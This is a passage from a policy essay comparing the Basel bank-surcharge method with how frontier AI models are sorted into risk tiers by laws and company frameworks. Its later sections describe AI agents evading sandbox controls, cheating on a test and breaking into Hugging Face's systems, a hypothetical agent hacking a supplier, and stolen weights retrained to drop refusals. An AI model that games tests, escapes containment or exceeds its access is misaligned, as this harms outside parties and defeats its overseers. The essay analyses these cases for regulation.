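3. The category is worth a fifth of the total, so its uncapped score was 228 × 5 = 1,140.

JPMorgan's share of the sample's custody, payments and underwriting business therefore averaged about 11.4%. Trading volume was not yet an indicator. Without the cap, the bank would have been in bucket 5, with a surcharge of 3.5%.

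Supervisors can override a score only in exceptional cases, and only because of the impact of a failure. They can't argue that a bank is unlikely to fail, or that its home country is good at winding up failed banks. The second restriction resembles FEMA's refusal to give dam owners credit for evacuation. A bank's home supervisor needs stronger evidence to lower its surcharge than to raise it, and the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. This makes it harder for supervisors to favour their own banks.

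### How much safer a large bank has to be

To decide how much extra capital to require, the Basel Committee compared each large bank with a *reference bank*, one whose failure would do no more damage than supervisors could accept. The collapse of a G-SIB would do more damage, so it has to be less likely. The Committee's *expected-impact* rule makes probability times damage the same for both:

PD of large bank × LGD of large bank = PD of reference bank × LGD of reference bank

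Dividing both sides by the large bank's LGD gives the highest acceptable probability of failure:

PD of large bank = PD of reference bank × (LGD of reference bank ÷ LGD of large bank)

If the large bank's collapse would do four times as much damage as the reference bank's, the large bank must be a quarter as likely to fail. For example, if the reference bank has a 2% chance of failing in a year, the large bank can have at most a 0.5% chance. The failure probabilities permitted in aviation also fall as the damage rises, though in five steps.

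Under the rule, regulators need only a general relationship between capital and failure that they can apply to every bank, so nobody has to estimate how likely JPMorgan in particular is to fail. The drawback is that a cautious bank and a reckless one with the same score get the same surcharge. Supervisors can demand more capital from the reckless bank under other rules, but the surcharge alone equalizes expected damage only if banks with the same capital ratio are about equally likely to fail.

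The Committee assumed that the collapse of the highest-scoring bank would do three to five times as much damage as that of the reference bank. It then used two methods to estimate how much extra capital the highest-scoring bank would need. The first, based on banks' past losses, gave roughly 2% to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, while the second, a model based on share prices, gave 5% to 8%. JPmorgan's current extra requirement of 2.5% is consistent with the first range and far below the second.

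The Committee acknowledged that these estimates were rough and that the rule would require too little capital if policymakers are risk-averse, because multiplying probability by damage treats a rare disaster as equivalent to a common nuisance. Kaplan and Garrick made the same objection. The rule also leaves out the cost of capital. A separate study for the Committee estimated that each extra percentage point of capital for these banks would slow economic growth by 0.007 percentage points a year for eight years. It estimated that the whole scheme would bring an annual benefit of 0.4% to 0.5% of GDP by making crises less frequent.

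### Estimating both sides of the rule

Jiron, Passmore and Werman of the Federal Reserve tried to replace the Basel Committee's judgements with estimates, starting with the probability of failure. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, published their paper.

No G-SIB had failed in their data, because governments had rescued the ones in trouble. The researchers therefore counted a bank as failed if it lost at least 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets in a year, enough to use up a buffer that all banks hold above their minimum capital. They collected annual results from 1990 to 2018 for 351 banks with more than $50 billion in assets. They fitted a curve to the worst 7.5% of the results (181 of 2,404) using *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics for estimating the chance of extremely rare events.

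According to this curve, a bank with no surcharge has a 2.15% chance of failing in a year, and a 1% surcharge reduces the chance to 1.45%. Combining the curve with the expected-impact rule gives a formula for the surcharge:

extra capital (%) = 8.5 × (relative damage^0.28 − 1)

Relative damage is the damage from the large bank's collapse divided by the damage from the reference bank's.

| Relative damage | Permitted chance of failure per year | Extra capital |
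|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15% | None |
| 2 | 1.08% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.72% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.54% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.43% | 4.8% |

A bank whose collapse would do four times the damage therefore needs a surcharge of about 4%. Under the Committee's assumption of three to five times the damage, the surcharge would need to be 3.1% to 4.8%, which is more than JPMorgan's 2.5%. The true figure could be higher, because government support during past crises improved the banks' results. It could also be lower, because the calculation assumes that banks hold no more capital than they have to.

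To estimate the damage, Jiron and colleagues used two methods. The first finds the damage curve that best reproduces the surcharges banks already had. The second uses share prices from 2013 to 2018 to estimate how much further the world stock market falls on its bad days when a particular bank's shares drop sharply. The two methods give very different surcharges for some banks:

| Bank (end of 2018) | Actual surcharge | Fitted to existing surcharges | Based on share prices |
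|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2.5% | 2.58% | 5.81% |
| HSBC | 2.0% | 1.98% | 3.51% |
| Barclays | 1.5% | 1.38% | 1.47% |
| State Street | 1.0% | 0.93% | 0.09% |

The close match in the third column is little evidence that the existing surcharges are right, because the researchers chose the curve to match them. The share prices are independent evidence, and they suggest that the surcharges are too low for the very largest banks and too high for many smaller ones. But a fall in share prices is also only a proxy for damage to the economy, and Jiron and colleagues don't claim that either method is correct.

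They also questioned the 130-point cutoff, which supervisors had agreed on by consensus. They looked instead for the score above which a bank has no close equivalents, and arrived at about 150. A cutoff of 150 would have removed UniCredit, Standard Chartered and Toronto Dominion from the list. The existing surcharges imply that the damage jumps by about 43% when a bank crosses the cutoff, but the share prices show no clear jump.

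### What the indicators miss

Jiron and colleagues point out that nobody has linked the score to measured losses. A bank with 400 points has twice the weighted market share of a bank with 200, but its collapse might do only slightly more damage, or three times as much.

The cap on substitutability shows how much the score depends on judgement. The Committee introduced it in 2013, after the category had a greater effect than it intended on banks that dominate payments, custody and underwriting. But a bank above the cap can take over more of the world's payments without raising its score. Jiron and colleagues would remove the cap and replace the buckets with a smooth curve, so that any growth in the score would increase the surcharge. The buckets do have the advantage of keeping a bank's capital requirement from changing with every small movement in its score.

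The Basel Committee later added trading volume as a thirteenth indicator and said it would look for a way to remove the cap, which is still in the standard. Its amendment *G-SIB assessment methodology review process* (2021) replaced reviews every three years with continuous monitoring.

### Trimming the score at year-end

At the end of 2018, JPMorgan was only eight points above bucket 3. Dropping into that bucket would have cut its surcharge by half a percentage point, or $5 billion for every $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Most of the indicators are amounts on the last day of the financial year, so a bank near a boundary can benefit from shrinking for a few days and then growing again, which regulators call *window dressing*.

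The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) reports evidence of year-end window dressing by banks, and warns that it can put banks in the wrong bucket or keep them off the list. The Committee's researchers attributed about half of the year-end contractions they observed to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. The adjustments were especially large in derivatives, one of the three complexity indicators. Complexity contributed more than any other category to the changes in scores on the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

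Three industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the evidence was not robust. They represent firms that would have to do the additional reporting, so their scepticism is unsurprising. But the case for changing the measurement doesn't depend on the exact amount of window dressing, because a single day's figures are a poor guide to a bank's importance over a year.

The Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year, preferably of daily values. Suppose a bank holds €1,000 billion of derivatives for 360 days and cuts them to €700 billion for the last five. The year-end figure is €700 billion, but the daily average is about €996 billion, so the bank gains almost nothing from the cut. The figures for payments, underwriting and trading volume already cover the whole year. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window dressing on 16 October and opened a consultation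 on the scoring method the same day.

### Scores that depend on other banks

Window dressing by one bank also raises the scores of others. Suppose two banks each hold €100 billion of a sample total of €1,000 billion, so both score 1,000 on that indicator. If the first cuts its holding to €50 billion, the total falls to €950 billion. The first bank's score drops to 526, and the second's rises to 1,053 even though its holding hasn't changed.

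If every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change, although a collapse would presumably do much more damage. The Department of Energy's thresholds avoid this problem because a building with 70 curies of plutonium stays in the same category no matter how much neighbouring buildings hold.

A bank's score can also fall because its competitors grow. Risk.net reported in *China G-Sib scores tell story of lenders’ decade-long rise* that Chinese banks' combined score nearly doubled in almost a decade, to 2,002 points. Before the cap, the scores of all sampled banks add up to 10,000, so most of that increase had to come out of other banks' scores, whether or not those banks had shrunk.

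The Committee originally planned to keep the sample totals fixed for three years at a time, to give banks an absolute target. It dropped the idea because it couldn't adequately correct for exchange rates, and because scores would have jumped whenever it updated the totals. It now updates them every year. The bucket boundaries have stayed the same since the end of 2012, but they are based on market share rather than the damage a bank's collapse would do.

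### Failure without a single cause

A bank can fail because of bad loans, a run by depositors, fraud or a cyberattack, and regulators could never list every possible cause in advance. They would face the same difficulty with a general-purpose AI model. The Basel method avoids this problem by measuring how much of the financial system depends on the bank. The Basel Committee (2026) noted in May that malicious use of frontier AI models could change the speed and scale of cyber incidents. This might make some banks more likely to fail, but supervisors don't need to recalculate any bank's score because of it.

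The score ignores the cause of a bank's failure, so it loses some information. If a bank fails because of its own fraud, its competitors may be healthy enough to take over its payments. In a general crisis, they may be struggling too, and the damage could be far greater.

An AI regulator could take a similar approach, with indicators such as how many essential services rely on a model. But a bank's collapse is easy to recognise, whereas an AI model might do its worst damage while it appears to be working normally. Bank regulators also have decades of data on bank losses, so they know roughly how much capital it takes to halve a bank's chance of failing. AI regulators have no comparable estimates. Even if they knew that one model's failure would do four times as much damage as another's, they couldn't calculate which safeguards would make it a quarter as likely.

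## How frontier AI is sorted into tiers today

Lawmakers sort AI models mainly by how much computation went into training them, and AI companies sort their own models by what the models can do. Neither group starts, as dam regulators do, by estimating how many people a failure would kill. Most of these schemes mention deaths and dollar losses, but usually to specify which dangers a developer should look for once its model is in a tier.

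### The European Union

The EU AI Act has an upper tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Engineers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

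training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds it.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It can then argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also move a smaller model into the tier, for example because thousands of European businesses use it.

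The presumption does not depend on probability, even though the Act defines risk as probability combined with severity. Probability comes in later, when developers in the tier have to assess and reduce their models' systemic risks. Balmforth proposed the same order for English reservoirs, with the harm a failure would do determining whether the owner has to estimate its likelihood. Safeguards probably can't take a model out of the European tier, since the developer's argument has to rest on the characteristics of the model itself. But a developer could claim that some safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, are among those characteristics.

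### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims.

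According to Singer and colleagues, the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* identifies these as the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same four duties recur across American and international rules: to write a safety framework, publish it, test for dangerous capabilities, and reduce the dangers.

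SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

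"Foreseeable and material" is a test of likelihood, but the law sets no minimum probability, just as FEMA sets none for a "realistic" dam failure. A danger that depends on a series of very unlikely coincidences would presumably fail the test. The test doesn't affect which developers are in the tier. That depends only on whether a developer has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, however much catastrophic risk its model poses.

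The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, copies most of California's definition. Both exclude harm from information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks). They therefore count only the incremental consequence, the harm beyond what would have happened anyway.

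The exception for foundation models requires companies to compare their models with textbooks and search engines rather than with each other's models. Without it, two companies whose models gave equally good instructions for making a nerve agent could each point to the other's model and say that its own added nothing.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

The legal and company definitions of catastrophe vary widely, and all of them are far above FEMA's line for the top class of dams.

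| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA's high-hazard dam | One expected death | Not needed |
| Incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill | 10 deaths | $100 million |
| California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion |
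| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's first framework, of 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

New York's legislature passed its version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objects that Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for its figures. She warns that a company could otherwise argue for a higher death threshold to put its own model in a lower tier. Trieste had the same problem with dams when he defined "few" deaths as six and admitted that the number was arbitrary.

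She also objects that Anthropic counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". That would leave out a model that helped start a chain of events ending in disaster, or several models that were each harmless alone. California's wording, "materially contribute", is broader, but its definition covers only single incidents. If criminals used one model in ten separate attacks with 40 casualties each, none of the attacks would meet the definition, despite a total of 400 casualties.

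I don't think the exact death threshold in California's law matters much, because it only determines which dangers developers' frameworks have to cover. A developer looking for ways its model could help kill 50 people will look in much the same places as one worried about 500. The threshold would matter much more if it determined whether a government could block a model.

### Training compute as a proxy for consequence

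Compute has several advantages as a proxy. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator can have duties in place before the model exists. An auditor can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. Nobody has to run a dangerous experiment to determine whether a model exceeds the threshold.

The amount of plutonium in a building has similar advantages as a measure, and it also limits how much harm an accident can do. Compute sets no such limit. It is evidence of how capable a model is likely to be, which is in turn evidence of how much harm the model could do.

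The first of those links weakens over time because developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, roughly the pace that the research group Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 10²⁵, and a developer could reach it while staying well below California's threshold.

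The FRONTIER Act handles gains in training efficiency badly. It requires a Commerce Department official to account for them when setting the threshold to cover models that present catastrophic risk, but it only allows the official to raise the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since dangerous models would need less compute.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The FRONTIER Act counts the compute for a model's original training and for later changes such as fine-tuning, but doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. The RAISE Act, as first passed, did cover a distilled copy of a frontier model if the compute to make the copy cost more than $5 million.

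The second link, from capability to harm, also depends on factors that training compute doesn't measure. A specialised biology model may need far less computation than a chatbot and still be more useful to someone designing a pathogen. Harm also depends on reach, but a model with a million users has the same training compute as an identical one that never leaves the laboratory. Shaw and colleagues found a similar gap in the French formula for dams, which uses height and volume but doesn't account for whether anyone lives downstream.

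The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* recommends several thresholds, including one for training compute, and crossing any one of them would bring a model under scrutiny. This would catch small but dangerous models, though it would also catch a larger number of harmless ones. Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* suggests that the European and Californian compute thresholds could work together as two tiers. This would be simple, but compute doesn't measure danger precisely enough to support it, because a model just above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP isn't necessarily more dangerous than one just below.

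Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers to oversee, but a poor way to decide how strict their duties should be. If a compute threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork, and the tests that follow should show that the model is harmless. The worst errors are at the bottom, as they are for the Department of Energy's category 3, because a dangerous model below the threshold may never undergo the tests that would reveal the danger.

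### Capability thresholds

AI companies' own frameworks use what the companies know about their models beyond total compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The report defines capability thresholds as points at which particular capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

Anthropic's first framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Level 2 covered general-purpose models that might give unreliable information about biological weapons, and level 3 covered models that could substantially increase the danger. Anthropic committed to testing again each time training compute grew fourfold and used the test results to set the level.

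Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could help significantly with known kinds of weapons, and the higher one if it could help significantly with novel weapons, which could do far more damage. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one.

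Anthropic released the newer model in two forms, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model with the same capabilities, so they are on the same side of the threshold. The safeguards affect who can use the model and for what. Similarly, a filter in a plutonium building doesn't change the building's category, but it counts in the safety analysis that follows.

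The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. Kasirzadeh had raised a related worry about Anthropic's first framework. Experts who try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model can find only what they think to test for, so a model may pass and end up in too low a tier. She also pointed out that the company classifies its own models.

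OpenAI's framework also has two thresholds, High and Critical. Future AGI's *Frontier Model Safety Analysis* (2026) lists three categories in which OpenAI applies them: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical needs them while it is still in development.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. The fixed date serves the same purpose as California's exception for foundation models. If OpenAI compared each new model with the best tools of the day, the baseline would rise with every release, and small increases could add up to a large danger without any one model reaching High.

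Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, safeguards could change a model's score. The company scored each model before and after mitigation and could deploy it only if the second score was medium or lower. The 2025 version bases the threshold on capability, and OpenAI then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out similar steps. The company assesses a model's "inherent risk", applies mitigations, assesses the "residual risk", and then decides whether to accept it. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and lower Tracked Capability Levels give an earlier signal. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

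The capability thresholds depend on what would happen if someone attempted a biological attack with the model's help, not on how many people want to commit one or how likely one of them is to try. A company therefore could not move its model below a threshold on the grounds that biological terrorism is extremely rare. The thresholds still involve a conditional probability, the chance that an attempt succeeds, just as an estimate of dam deaths includes the chance that someone in the flood zone dies.

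### Proposals in the United States

The FRONTIER Act would add tiers based on money to its compute threshold. Both tests cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by a verifier that the government has licensed |

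A company's finances help show whether it can afford an assessment and how many customers it has, but they are little help in judging how dangerous its model is. Two companies could train equally capable models, and the verifier would check only the one with more revenue.

The verifier would have to consider probability, because it would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. A developer could therefore satisfy the verifier by making a disaster less likely, but would stay in the tier and face the next assessment.

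Another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require certain companies to be able to suspend or shut down their AI systems. It covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the bill's subject as AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill doesn't test whether a system can cause such harm.

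As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in dollars lets developers train larger models without entering the tier. If cloud prices halve, $100 million buys twice as much computation. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which would give the government a chance to correct this.

The Secretary could order a company to act only after deciding that an incident had already occurred. One kind of incident is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds don't require casualties, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitor. Under the bill, the Secretary would also consider requiring companies to prepare graduated responses, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, matched to the severity and immediacy of the danger. These powers depend on evidence about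 a particular system, whereas an FAA severity grade can apply to a system that has never failed.

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 uses what a model could do as the criterion for blocking it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which draws on a copy that Politico obtained, reports that the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people (the article gives both "more than 50" and "50 or more"). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control.

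Under the draft, independent evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. Anthropic (2026) had published the policy behind the draft in June, asking developers to test their models for four listed risks and publish a summary of the results.

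TechSpot jokes that a model that did $999 million of damage and killed 49 people would apparently be fine. Any fixed threshold has this problem, but it is more serious here than in California because lawyers would argue in court about which side of it a model falls on. Estimates of the death toll from an attack that has never happened could easily range from ten to ten thousand. A judge would have to decide whether "could" means the worst case, the most likely case or something in between, and that choice might matter more than whether Congress wrote 50 or 100. The judge would probably also hear arguments about likelihood and safeguards, whatever the law's wording.

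*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have the government define the tiers. Under the proposal, NIST, the federal standards institute, would develop a common scale of hazard levels with the national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have its own required safeguards. The agencies would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies and check that each model had the safeguards for its level.

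The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Department of Energy gives a building no credit for filters or careful staff when it assigns a category, whereas biologists consider whether a vaccine or treatment exists when they group microbes by danger. The choice of biosafety level also depends on what the laboratory plans to do with the microbe.

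An AI scale based on the nuclear categories would ignore a developer's filters. One based on biosafety practice might give a model a lower level if the world had good defences, such as vaccine stockpiles, against the attacks it could assist. The proposal doesn't specify which approach to use or define any levels, so it can't be applied as written.

### Tiers based on expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for putting probability into the tiers. It defines a risk tier as a category based on expected harm, with the required responses fixed in advance. The memo came out of a 2025 meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

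They illustrate this with a chart of likelihood against severity. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but if those chances rose to 95% and 5%, both might be unacceptable. Safeguards can move a system to a lower tier by making a harm less likely or less severe. If safeguards can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the developer shouldn't deploy the system.

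Caputo and colleagues recognise that nobody can fill in such a chart for every danger. They recommend three methods, in order of preference:

1. Estimate likelihood and severity in numbers where the evidence allows it. Cybersecurity is a good candidate because companies already report attacks, and small AI-assisted attacks are likely to come before large ones.
2. Where numbers aren't possible, write a set of representative scenarios. A scenario that came fully true would mark the top tier, and partial versions would mark lower ones.
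3. Where scenarios don't work either, use capabilities.

They consider loss of control one of the dangers that are hard to quantify, because the possible outcomes vary so much. For such a danger, following their advice would mean doing something close to what the companies already do.

Caputo and colleagues' criticisms of capability tests are a good reason to want something better. A test can show that a model can do something, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it can't, so the results are only a lower bound on its abilities. Models can also be very good at one task and poor at a similar one, which makes gaps in testing dangerous. The harm also depends on who has access to the model and what defences they face, which a company can't learn by testing the model alone. Caputo and colleagues want government bodies such as AI security institutes to supply that information.

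The memo also proposes that developers repeat the classification, starting before training and continuing after release. A dam's hazard class changes when people build houses downstream, and an AI model's tier could similarly change when a developer connects the model to new tools or criminals become more skilled.

### How far each regime depends on consequence

| Regime | What decides the tier | Does probability affect the tier? | Can safeguards lower the tier? |
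|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | No, but developers assess it afterwards | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 (New York and Illinois are similar) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, then revenue | No, though "foreseeable and material" shapes the duties | No |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Dangerous capabilities | Not the chance that someone attempts an attack | No, but they affect whether the company can release the model |
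| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, then revenue and spending | No, but verifiers weigh it afterwards | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Cost of computing, and revenue | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Potential for $1 billion in damage or about 50 casualties | Not explicitly, but a judge might consider it | Not stated in TechSpot's account |
| November 2026 hazard scale | Levels that federal agencies would define | Undecided | Undecided |
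| Oxford memo | Expected harm | Yes | Yes |

Almost every regime assigns tiers without considering the probability of failure, but not all of them classify by consequence. The American compute and revenue thresholds don't measure the probability of failure, and they largely don't measure its consequences either. California would put a harmless model in its tier if training it took enough computation. The European Union comes somewhat closer to classifying by consequence, because the Commission can consider a model's capabilities and reach.

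Of the schemes now in use, the company frameworks are the most consequence-based. They rate a model by how bad the result could be if someone tries to misuse it or if it misbehaves. They mostly leave out how many people use the model. They also define their tiers by skills rather than death tolls, so they can't distinguish a model that could help kill a thousand people from one that could help kill a million unless the two harms require different skills. Anthropic's draft bill names the consequence directly, but it has only one threshold, which applies only when the government wants to stop a release. The Oxford memo is the only one of these schemes that is explicitly risk-based.

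## What counts as failure in a general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose model can fail in many ways, whereas a dam fails by releasing water, and an assessor can work out where the water would go. The model might follow a criminal's instructions perfectly, or seem to work normally while thousands of businesses rely on the same mistake. Anyone classifying a model by consequence therefore has to decide which failure to assume.

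*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the hazard, the event and the consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Company frameworks mostly classify models by hazard. Classifying them by consequence requires specifying the event as well.

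### Four failures to assume

The most familiar failure is misuse by a customer. Suppose a criminal gang opens an ordinary account and asks the model to break into the billing systems of several hundred hospitals, and the model does so. AI-run attacks of this general kind have already happened. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of a large espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself.

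Someone could also steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Suppose an employee sells a copy to a foreign intelligence service, which retrains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and runs it on its own computers. The developer can no longer see what the model is doing or cut off access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss of control for *open-weight* models, whose weights developers publish for anyone to download. It adds that retraining and running the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the main worry is well-resourced attackers.

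A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to finish a job overnight, and the job turns out to be impossible. The agent breaks into a supplier's network to look for a way to complete it.

A model can repeat one error across many users. Suppose 40,000 companies use the same model to write software, and it gives many of them the same insecure login page. An attacker who discovers the flaw can exploit it at every company that uses the page. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few models underlie a large share of applications, a shared flaw can make many of those applications fail together.

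FEMA classifies a dam by its worst realistic failure. The same rule would suit AI models, because it would stop a developer from classifying its model by the mildest failure.

### Whether classification must begin before release

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in largely to agents trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release and that was running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

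*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents obtained some private data and credentials, but that Hugging Face found no sign they had altered public models or datasets. The incident shows that a model with no customers can harm outsiders, though it is not evidence that such a model could kill people.

A rule that takes effect at release could miss a model that its developer keeps for internal research. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must give regulators a safety report before placing a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That deadline never arrives if the model stays internal. Compute thresholds have an advantage here because a developer can count training compute whether or not it plans a release.

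Even classifying a model at the end of training might be too late. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on. A developer could instead assign a provisional tier before training, based on planned compute and the abilities of its previous model, and revise it as test results come in. Aircraft manufacturers similarly grade failures before settling a system's design.

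OpenAI has since adopted a somewhat similar rule. It monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing, so the rule applies long before release.

### Whether to give credit for safeguards

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that many AI developers measure how much risk a model adds to some baseline. Anyone classifying a model still has to decide whether to measure the added risk with its safeguards on or off.

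Some safeguards wouldn't affect a consequence-based tier. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. That makes a break-in less likely but doesn't change how much damage it would do.

Monitoring can stop an attack partway through. OpenAI believes its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on those tests. Someone classifying the model could have put it in a lower tier by giving credit for monitoring that was switched off.

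Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify. It changes the weights, so it resembles storing radioactive material in a nonflammable solution, which the Department of Energy does count. But the solution stays nonflammable if stolen, while a thief can retrain a model to stop refusing. Tse and colleagues also report that retraining on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

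It might therefore be reasonable to count refusals as a safeguard when the assumed failure is misuse by a customer, but not when it is theft. If the worst of the four failures sets the tier, that will often be theft, and counting refusals will not change the tier.

### What to compare the harm with

Incremental consequence depends on what would have happened without the model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* identifies two possible baselines for this comparison. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI systems, and a *post-AI baseline* is one that includes the most dangerous models already available.

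When the baseline includes other AI models, a model's incremental consequence shrinks as those models catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The estimate is based on Epoch's cybersecurity index, where the open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157 and its GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162, while the leading closed models scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

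If that gap holds, a new leading model will add little to what attackers can download about half a year after its release. A tier based on this comparison would need an expiry date, and the date would depend on the test:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
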